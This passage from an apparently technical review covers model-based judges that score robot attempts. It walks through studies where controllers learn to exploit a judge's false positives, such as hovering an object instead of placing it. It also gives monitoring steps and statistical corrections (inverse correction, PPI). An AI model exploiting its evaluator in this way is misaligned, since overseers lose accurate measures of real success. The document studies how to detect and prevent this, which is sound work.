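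Some of the new instructions describe success in more detail. Others are fitted to the model's mistakes, such as one that describes a blue stick as red because of how the stick appears next to the gripper. Such wording could stop working if the camera moved, and Gumbsch and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting. Another instruction tells the judge to ignore slight rotation or misalignment, which changes the intended outcome if alignment matters.

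The researchers then compared five model-based judges on four simulated tasks, with the same learning algorithm and ten training runs each. Controllers trained on the true outcome peaked at about 60 to 80 per cent success. Those trained with RoboReward-8B or RoboCLIP had no meaningful success on any task, and those trained with GVL or Qwen3-VL with the original instruction had limited success on some. Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40 per cent and came close to the true reward on a task where the controller pushed a coffee mug.

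Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that false positives explain most of these differences. The evidence for this is good in the case of Qwen3-VL, because only its instruction changed. The other judges differ in several ways. RoboReward-8B, for example, learned from real robots and gives partial credit, so an unfinished attempt in the simulator could still earn much of the reward. Measuring every judge's error rates on the same attempts would show how much of the difference comes from false positives.

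Demo2Reward also includes a test on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the controller did roughly as well as one trained with a hand-written success rule, and its success rate was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction. The test covered one task, with three training runs for each reward.

### A judge trained on relabelled and trimmed videos

RoboReward-8B did much better in its developers' own tests on a real robot. Lee and colleagues built it to address a shortage of recorded failures. Their main source, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million robot demonstrations, and all the ones they used were successes.

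The researchers turned successes into failures by relabelling and trimming. Relabelling changes the instruction but keeps the video, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Trimming ends the video early under the original instruction. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned wrong instructions for scores 1 to 4, a smaller model wrote those instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejected examples whose score did not fit the scale. The researchers added RoboArena attempts, which include natural failures and human scores, and fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples.

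The benchmark contains another 2,831 examples, whose task descriptions do not appear in the training data. The table gives the mean absolute error for seven of the 22 models. This is the average distance between the judge's score and the label on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Judge | All collections | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
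| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Error varies widely across the collections being averaged. RoboReward-8B's error was 0.100 on a collection of simple placing tasks and 1.394 on one in which two arms handle a towel.

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped create and filter the labels. One person checked each test example, with GPT-5 mini's reasoning on the screen, and discarded those whose label seemed wrong. But GPT-5 mini also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores, so this advantage probably doesn't explain its whole lead.

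The artificial failures helped mainly on the collections that contain them. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model without any, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. Leaving out only the trimmed videos gave an overall error of 1.075 and a RoboArena error of 0.813. The researchers conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single robot platform, is too narrow to prepare a judge for other robots. But the same relabelling and trimming produced the failures in the rest of the benchmark, so the model may have partly learned to recognise artificial failures. A test on natural failures from other robots would distinguish between the two explanations.

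In simulation, the researchers also checked whether a more accurate judge trains a better controller. They took versions of one model from different stages of fine-tuning, measured each one's error on recorded attempts, and used each as a reward on three tasks. Accuracy correlated with the controller's final performance at 0.83, which is a good reason to test a judge on recordings before training with it. However, the versions ranged from the unadapted model to the fully trained one, so the correlation is less useful for choosing between two good judges. Mean absolute error also treats a score two points too high the same as one two points too low.

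The real-robot experiment fine-tuned a controller that already had some ability. Training ran for 6,000 steps, with a reward at the end of each attempt. The percentages are success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

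The order matches the benchmark, where RoboReward-8B also had the lower error of the two models. Its lead over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2, is unlikely to be chance, but the human reward's lead over RoboReward-8B, 15 to 10, could be. As Gumbsch and colleagues point out, the comparison rests on single training runs. The 20 trials therefore show only how good one trained controller is, and another run with the same reward might have turned out differently. The rewards also differed in form as well as accuracy, because the person gave only 0 or 1 while both models gave scores from 1 to 5.

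Gemini gave full marks when the gripper was still holding the toy monkey above the towel, which may explain its poor result on that task. It even described the robot as placing the monkey on the towel. If Gemini often made this mistake, the controller gained nothing by letting go. The 18 failed trials after training should show whether the controller learned to hold the monkey above the towel.

On the drawer task, Gemini scored a failure too high and a success too low, and its description of the success ended with the gripper about to grasp. The controller still improved from 2 successes in 20 attempts to 9, a gain that would rarely occur by chance.

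### Training inside a learned video simulator

Real attempts are slow and wear out the robot, so *World-Gymnast* trains the controller inside WorldGym's video model and uses GPT-4o to judge the predicted frames. The video model adds another source of error, because it may show an eggplant stuck to a gripper that would have missed it in reality. A judge that reads those frames correctly will still reward a failure.

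The learning algorithm compares attempts with one another. From each starting image the controller makes eight attempts, and the signal for attempt k is

A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

where r_k is its reward, 0 or 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose all eight fail but the judge passes one. That attempt gets a signal of about +2.5 and the others about −0.35 each, so the controller learns to imitate the false success. Had the judge rejected all eight, the algorithm would have discarded the group, because identical rewards contain no information about which attempt was better. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and independent errors, 57 per cent of groups made up entirely of failures would contain at least one false success.

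Despite this, the trained controller did better on real robots. The table gives success rates over about 50 attempts per task at the AutoEval stations, including those for a controller trained in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator.

| Task | Before training | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
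| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The gains on the eggplant tasks far exceed the measurement uncertainty. They are also good evidence because AutoEval uses real images and a different judge from the one in training. *World-Gymnast* also reports that success inside the video model rose from 58 to 74 per cent, and to 81 per cent with more varied instructions or extra tasks. Those figures are much weaker evidence, because a controller that had learned to exploit the simulator or the judge would do well there too.

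The controller's success rate at closing the drawer did not improve at first. Further training that started from the real robot's first camera image raised it from 62 to 100 per cent, but performance on the other tasks generally fell. When the controller instead learned by imitating simulated attempts that a model judged successful, it reached only 10 and 17 per cent on the eggplant tasks.

### When an imperfect reward is good enough

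None of these judges was accurate, yet several improved a controller. This supports the common reply to concerns about reward errors that a reward only has to be roughly right. The two cases in the first table show when that is true. Training favours real success if the judge gives it a higher average reward than any failure the controller can find.

A judge that misses a third of successes but passes almost no failures meets this condition, which may be why Demo2Reward could match a hand-written rule on the real arm. The original Assemble-Nut judge did not meet it, because picking up the nut earned a reward and was easier than finishing the task. An evaluator can't use an average error rate to determine whether a judge meets the condition, because that depends on the worst failure the controller can reach. Staged failures will reveal the ones that people think of, but training may expose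 others, particularly if it runs for a long time or the controller can move in many ways.

### Monitoring a training run

The practical answer is to keep measuring the outcome as the controller changes.

1. Before training, choose an engineered metric or arrange for people to label a sample of attempts, and keep both out of the reward.
2. At regular checkpoints, run new attempts and plot the measured success rate next to the judge's pass rate.
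3. Watch the highest-scoring attempts, if possible from a camera that the judge doesn't have.
4. Recalculate the judge's recall and false positive rate on attempts by the current controller.
5. Stop when the score keeps rising and measured success does not, and return to the checkpoint with the highest measured success.

In a simulator, the metric is easy to compute for every attempt. With real robots, people usually have to label a sample, and the choice of sample matters. In the hovering example, the true success rate falls from 26 per cent in round 1 to 19 per cent in round 2. With 50 random attempts labelled in each round, the difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so the fall would be easy to miss. Watching 20 attempts that the judge passed in round 1 would expose the problem, because about 16 would show a cup in mid-air. Adding a few rejected attempts to the sample helps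 catch successes the judge missed.

It is also useful to plot the share of passed attempts that really succeeded. If the judge's error rates stay constant, this share must rise as the controller improves. With random errors, it rises from 26 per cent in round 0 to 70, 94 and 99 per cent in the next three rounds. In the hovering case, it falls to 19, 13 and 9 per cent while the score rises, so the judge's error rates must have got worse.

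Success can fall, or diverge from the score, without the controller exploiting the judge. In the experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues, success fell slightly after its peak even with the true reward, probably because the learning algorithm was unstable. A fall in measured success is more suspicious if the score rises at the same time. If the judge gives partial credit, the average score may rise early in training because the robot is getting closer to the goal but not yet reaching it. Plotting the share of attempts that receive full marks avoids this false alarm.

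After stopping training, the evaluator should find the failure behind the extra passes and change the judge's evidence or question so that the judge can detect it. The evaluator should then test the revised judge on both old and new attempts before resuming training from the earlier checkpoint. Monitoring has to continue because the controller may learn to exploit another error in the judge. The final success rate should come from new attempts, since the rate used to choose the checkpoint tends to be slightly too high because the best of several noisy measurements is partly luck.

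## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect judge

A judge can score thousands of attempts in the time people need to label a hundred. Its pass rate alone is a biased estimate of how often the controller succeeds, but an evaluator can use the labelled attempts to estimate the bias and remove much of it.

### Undoing known error rates

Suppose a judge has the recall of 0.66 and the specificity of 0.90 that Wu and Gao measured for theirs. It passes 66 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, so a controller with a true success rate p has an average reported rate of

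q = 0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

The weak controller's true rate of 0.20 is reported as about 0.21, while the strong controller's true rate of 0.80 is reported as about 0.55. This shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 34.

With recall r and false positive rate f, solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. If the judge passes 40 per cent of 1,000 attempts, the corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.56, or about 0.54.

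Dividing by 0.56 also makes any error in q 1.8 times as large. The divisor r − f, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.55 would have a J of only 0.10, so the correction would make an error in q ten times as large. The formula can also return impossible values. With Wu and Gao's error rates, a reported rate of 0.05 would give −0.09, which means that chance lowered the reported rate or that the error rates are wrong for these attempts.

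Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in q, r and f. With 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the 95 per cent interval for the example runs from about 0.38 to 0.70. Two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the recall, so labelling more successes would narrow the interval most.

If people had labelled 100 randomly chosen attempts and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 0.050 instead of 0.078. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the inverse correction beats labels alone. If recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited judged attempts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough.

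### When the error rates do not carry over

The inverse correction also assumes that r and f are the same for the labelled attempts and those being corrected. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) measured two judges on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes, covering four tasks. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's precision and recall. The "reported" columns show the pass rate for a controller that succeeds half the time.

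| Task | GPT-4.1: recall | False positives | Reported | Gemini 2.5 Flash: recall | False positives | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 0.25 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 65% |
| Pick up | 0.54 | 0.16 | 35% | 0.84 | 0.54 | 69% |
| Put in | 0.74 | 0.02 | 38% | 0.65 | 0.18 | 42% |
| Put on | 0.75 | 0.03 | 39% | 0.87 | 0.42 | 64% |

An evaluator who measured GPT-4.1's errors on "put on" and used them to correct its scores on "move near" would estimate a 16 per cent success rate for a controller that succeeds half the time. In a pilot, four open-source models labelled every video a success, so r and f would both be 1 and the correction would divide by zero.

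Error rates can also depend on the controller. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), judges had to classify how attempts ended, including the kind of failure. Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 63 per cent of one controller's attempts and 44 per cent of another's, with 200 attempts each. Some of this gap may come from a different mix of outcomes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had nearly the same accuracy for all three controllers, between 50 and 53 per cent, but a judge can be equally accurate on two controllers and still make different kinds of errors on each. Error rates could also differ if the camera's view of the plate were blocked for one robot and not another.

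Correcting two controllers' scores with the judge's error rates on only one of them can make the comparison worse than leaving the scores alone. Suppose controllers A and B both succeed half the time, but B often stops with the cup just above the plate, so the judge passes 30 per cent of B's failures and 10 per cent of A's. If the judge's recall is 0.66 for both, the raw pass rates are 0.38 for A and 0.48 for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.50 for A and 0.68 for B, which widens B's false lead from 10 points to 18.

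*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting a judge's scores with shared error rates made the estimate worse. Two language models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correction with the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

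Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference rules out using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that using them is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

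### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating r and f. The evaluator draws a random sample of the attempts, has people label it, and measures how far the judge's average is from theirs. The estimate is

judge's mean on many attempts + (human mean − judge's mean) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 attempts and passes 40 per cent. From the same pool, the evaluator draws another 100 at random for people and the judge to score. People find 50 successes. The judge passes 38, because it misses 17 successes and passes 5 failures. The estimate is

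0.40 + (0.50 − 0.38) = 0.52

For each labelled attempt, the human verdict minus the judge's is 1 for a missed success, −1 for a false positive and 0 otherwise. These differences have a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 0.22 − 0.12², or about 0.206. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the 1,000 attempts is 0.24, so the standard error is

√(0.206/100 + 0.24/1,000) = 0.048

The 100 labels alone give an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.050. Adding a thousand judged attempts reduces the uncertainty very little, because the judge's mistakes add almost as much noise as its verdicts remove.

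A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight w:

human mean + w × (judge's mean on many − judge's mean on the labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the previous estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance between the human and judge verdicts, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts and by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled attempts and N the number of others. Here the covariance is 0.33 − 0.50 × 0.38 = 0.14, so

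w = 0.14 / (0.236 × 1.1) = 0.54

The estimate becomes 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.042. Getting the same standard error from labels alone would take roughly 143 labeled attempts. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the outcome, the best weight would be zero and the estimate would use only the labels, a safeguard that the inverse correction lacks.

More judged attempts would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, n labels are worth only n / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. In this example ρ is 0.58, so 100 labels can't be worth more than about 150. At a correlation of 0.9, they could be worth up to 526.

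| Method | Estimate | Standard error | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.40 | 0.015 | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out |
| Labels alone | 0.50 | 0.050 | The labelled sample is random |
| Inverse correction | 0.54 | 0.078 | The error rates are the same in both sets |
| PPI | 0.52 | 0.048 | The labelled sample is random |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.51 | 0.042 | The labelled sample is random |

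The first row has the smallest standard error and the worst estimate, because a standard error measures only random variation.

This example treats Wu and Gao's labelled counts as a random sample only for illustration. Wu and Gao deliberately chose 50 successes and 50 failures, so the human mean of 0.50 does not measure any controller's success rate. With such a sample, PPI can give a badly wrong estimate. If a controller really succeeded 20 per cent of the time, the judge would pass about 21 per cent of its attempts, and adding the 12-point correction would give 0.33. The inverse correction would recover 0.20, provided the judge's error rates were the same on those attempts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations where the labelled and judged sets had different success rates. PPI is therefore the better choice when the labelled sample is random, and the inverse correction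 is better when it is balanced.

PPI can correct for a judge that treats two controllers differently, provided people label a random sample from each. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval, which started at 5.9, excluded the true value. Comparing two controllers takes more labels than estimating a single rate. With 100 labels per controller and a standard error of 0.042 for each, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap under 12 points could easily be chance.

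### Simulated runs as a cheap substitute for real ones

PPI works with any easily obtained prediction of the outcome. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulator instead of a model-based judge. They tested a controller on real objects, repeated each test in simulation with a 3D model of the same object in the same position, and used the differences between the real and simulated results to correct the results of many additional simulated runs. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task.

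One controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Adding up to 700 simulated objects to 60 paired tests narrowed the 90 per cent interval from 0.187 to 0.16. This reduced the number of real tests needed to reach that width by over 25 per cent, compared with using real tests alone. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second controller, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 per cent.

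These savings are smaller than the 52 and 35 per cent that the formula for unlimited predictions allows. The method gives the simulator full weight, and its intervals are wider because they come with a guarantee for small samples.

When Badithela and colleagues left out one of π0's four starting positions, the correlation between simulated and real results fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. That position had been difficult both in reality and in simulation, so much of the earlier correlation must have come from the difference between it and the easier positions. A judge's correlation with human labels can depend on the mix of tasks in the same way, so a judge that reduces the number of human labels needed on a mixed set may not do so on a single task.

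The researchers took the extra simulated objects from a separate library, which they filtered for objects similar to the real ones. The guarantee covers the real objects only to the extent that the two sets are alike.

The same approach could correct evaluations that use generated video, where errors from the video model and the judge combine (*Physical AI*, 2026). Wu and Gao, for example, had real outcomes for the 455 attempts they regenerated, 65 for each of seven controllers. Comparing the judge's verdict on each generated video with the real outcome would measure both errors together. For a new controller, people would then need to run only a random subset of the attempts for real and label their outcomes.

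### Judges that state their confidence

Some judges return a probability. If it is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the attempts that receive 0.8 are successes. To test this, an evaluator sorts labelled attempts into bins by probability and plots the share of successes in each bin against the average probability, which produces a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

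ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share of successes in bin b − mean probability in bin b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

Chen tested RoboJev on a familiar type of robot, where the calibration error was 0.032 and the Brier score was 0.033. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, these rose to 0.148 and 0.162, and many probabilities were too low. The AUC was still 0.890, so the ranking of attempts remained more reliable than the probabilities. An evaluator could still use the score to pick the most promising recordings, but averaging the probabilities would probably underestimate the success rate.

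A low calibration error doesn't make a judge useful. Successes made up 57 per cent of the unfamiliar set, so a judge that always output 0.57 would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.245, worse than RoboJev's, and its AUC would be 0.5.

Calibration also depends on how often the controller succeeds. Suppose the judge's probability of 0.9 is correct when half the attempts succeed. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds and the judge reacts to successes and failures as before, the correct probability for the same evidence is about 0.32. A few dozen labelled attempts from the new setting can show whether the probabilities need adjusting.

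The judges that Saurabh and colleagues tested assigned high probabilities to their verdicts, whether right or wrong. On "move near", GPT-4.1 gave its chosen verdict an average probability of 0.98 and was right about 60 per cent of the time. Gemini averaged above 0.999 and was right about 58 per cent of the time. Across both models and all tasks, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error never exceeded 0.31 and was usually below 0.1. Ten runs of each model gave almost the same results, so repeating the query would not have revealed the doubtful cases either.

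Under abstention, the judge decides the clear cases and people decide the doubtful ones. This works better than reviewing a random selection only if the judge's errors are concentrated among its least confident verdicts. Suppose a judge makes 220 errors in 1,000 attempts and people can review 200. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 least confident verdicts will contain about 44 errors, as a random selection would, and 17.6 per cent of the final verdicts will be wrong. If those 200 contain half the errors, the figure falls to 11 per cent. Chen suggests RoboJev for review queues but has not measured this gain. The evaluator can estimate it by labelling a random sample and checking how many of the judge's errors fall among its least confident verdicts.

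The doubtful attempts can't also serve as the labelled sample for PPI, because they weren't chosen at random. The evaluator should use people's verdicts directly for those attempts, apply PPI to the rest using a labelled random sample of them, and weight the two results by the number of attempts in each group.

Human reviewers can't judge some attempts either. Chen's 200 community videos included 60 clear successes and the 65 attempts that were too ambiguous to classify, so the true success rate could be between 30 and 62.5 per cent. More reviewers watching the same videos might settle a few of the 65, but the rest need footage from another camera or a new attempt.

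### From a disagreement to the next test

A corrected average can be accurate while the judge keeps making the same mistake, so the correction doesn't help anyone who wants to train on the judge's individual scores. Saurabh and colleagues found three recurring errors in their judges, which passed attempts that were almost complete, attempts with the wrong object (a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can), and movements that resembled the task but left part of it undone. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, judges also reported contact and an attempted grasp when the gripper had touched nothing.

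The table lists these patterns and others an evaluator may see. Each cause is a hypothesis, and the test in the last column should show whether it is right.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes attempts that stop just short | The final gap is too small to see, or the prompt is too lenient | Add a close view of the end state and ask only about the gap |
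| Judge passes the wrong object | It gives the noun too little weight or can't tell the objects apart | Rescore the video with the other object's name |
| Judge passes a convincing movement with no result | It scores the motion instead of the outcome | Score the last frames alone, then stage a smooth miss |
| Judge describes contact that never happened | It fills in what usually happens in such scenes | Show a recording in which the gripper stays well away from the object |
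| Judge misses successes from one camera only | The deciding fact is out of view | Give a person the same frames |
| Judge misses successes from every camera | It applies a stricter standard than the raters | Have raters score a sample using the judge's prompt |
| Errors cluster in one controller | That controller has its own way of failing | Label a random sample of its attempts and estimate its error rates separately |
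| Verdict changes when the call is repeated | Random variation in the judge | Repeat the call five times and count the changes |
| Disagreements lie close to the metric's cutoff | The rule behind the label is too sharp or misplaced | Move the cutoff slightly and recompute the AUC |
| Judge and raters agree, but the robot's operator does not | They share a blind spot | Stage known failures and film them from a second angle |
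| Errors increase during training | The controller is exploiting a false positive | Watch the highest-scoring attempts from the latest checkpoint |

An evaluator should change one thing at a time and rerun the judge on the same labelled attempts. If they add a camera and rewrite the prompt together, they can't tell which change caused an improvement. After several rounds of changes, they need to measure the final error rates on new attempts.

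### What a report should state

1. The judge's exact version and settings, and the dates on which it ran.
2. The full prompt.
3. The evidence for each attempt, including the cameras, the number and timing of frames, and the image size.
4. The intended outcome, who labelled it and what they could see.
5. The judge's recall and false positive rate on the same kind of attempt, with the four counts behind them. A comparison needs these for each controller.
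6. How the evaluator chose the labelled attempts, how many there were and how many nobody could call.
7. The raw pass rate, the corrected rate and the correction method.
8. An interval, with a statement of which sources of variation it covers.

Wu and Gao meet much of this standard. They give the dated version of GPT-5, its reasoning setting, the complete prompt, the number and size of the frames, and the judge's agreement with people on a balanced sample. They don't give error rates for generated videos, which their judge scored in the main experiment.

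Computing the interval takes care when attempts share a task or a starting position. A thousand attempts at ten tasks are good evidence about those ten tasks, but for a claim about household chores in general, they are a sample of only ten. In that case the evaluator should resample whole tasks when computing the interval. Fiedler likewise recommends resampling in units that match the evaluation's design, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between the systems being compared.

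If the 100 labelled attempts in the PPI example had really been chosen at random, we could report the result as: "The controller succeeded in an estimated 51 per cent of attempts (95 per cent interval 43 to 59). The judge passed 40 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and we corrected this figure using human labels for a separate random sample of 100."

A new controller, or a substantial update to an old one, needs freshly labelled attempts because it may fail in new ways. *Physical AI* likewise notes that evaluation models may need to be validated again after a controller changes, even if the models themselves have not changed. Checking a new version of the judge takes less work, because the old labels are still valid and the evaluator only has to run the new version on the same recordings.

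This check is necessary even when the new version is better. Suppose an update raises the judge's recall from 0.66 to 0.90 and lowers its specificity from 0.90 to 0.80. Its agreement with people on Wu and Gao's balanced sample would rise from 78 to 85 per cent. But for a controller that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the reported success rate would rise from 21 to 34 per cent, and anyone comparing this month's score with last month's would think the controller had improved. Before comparing the two months, the evaluator should rescore last month's attempts with the new version and correct both months' rates.
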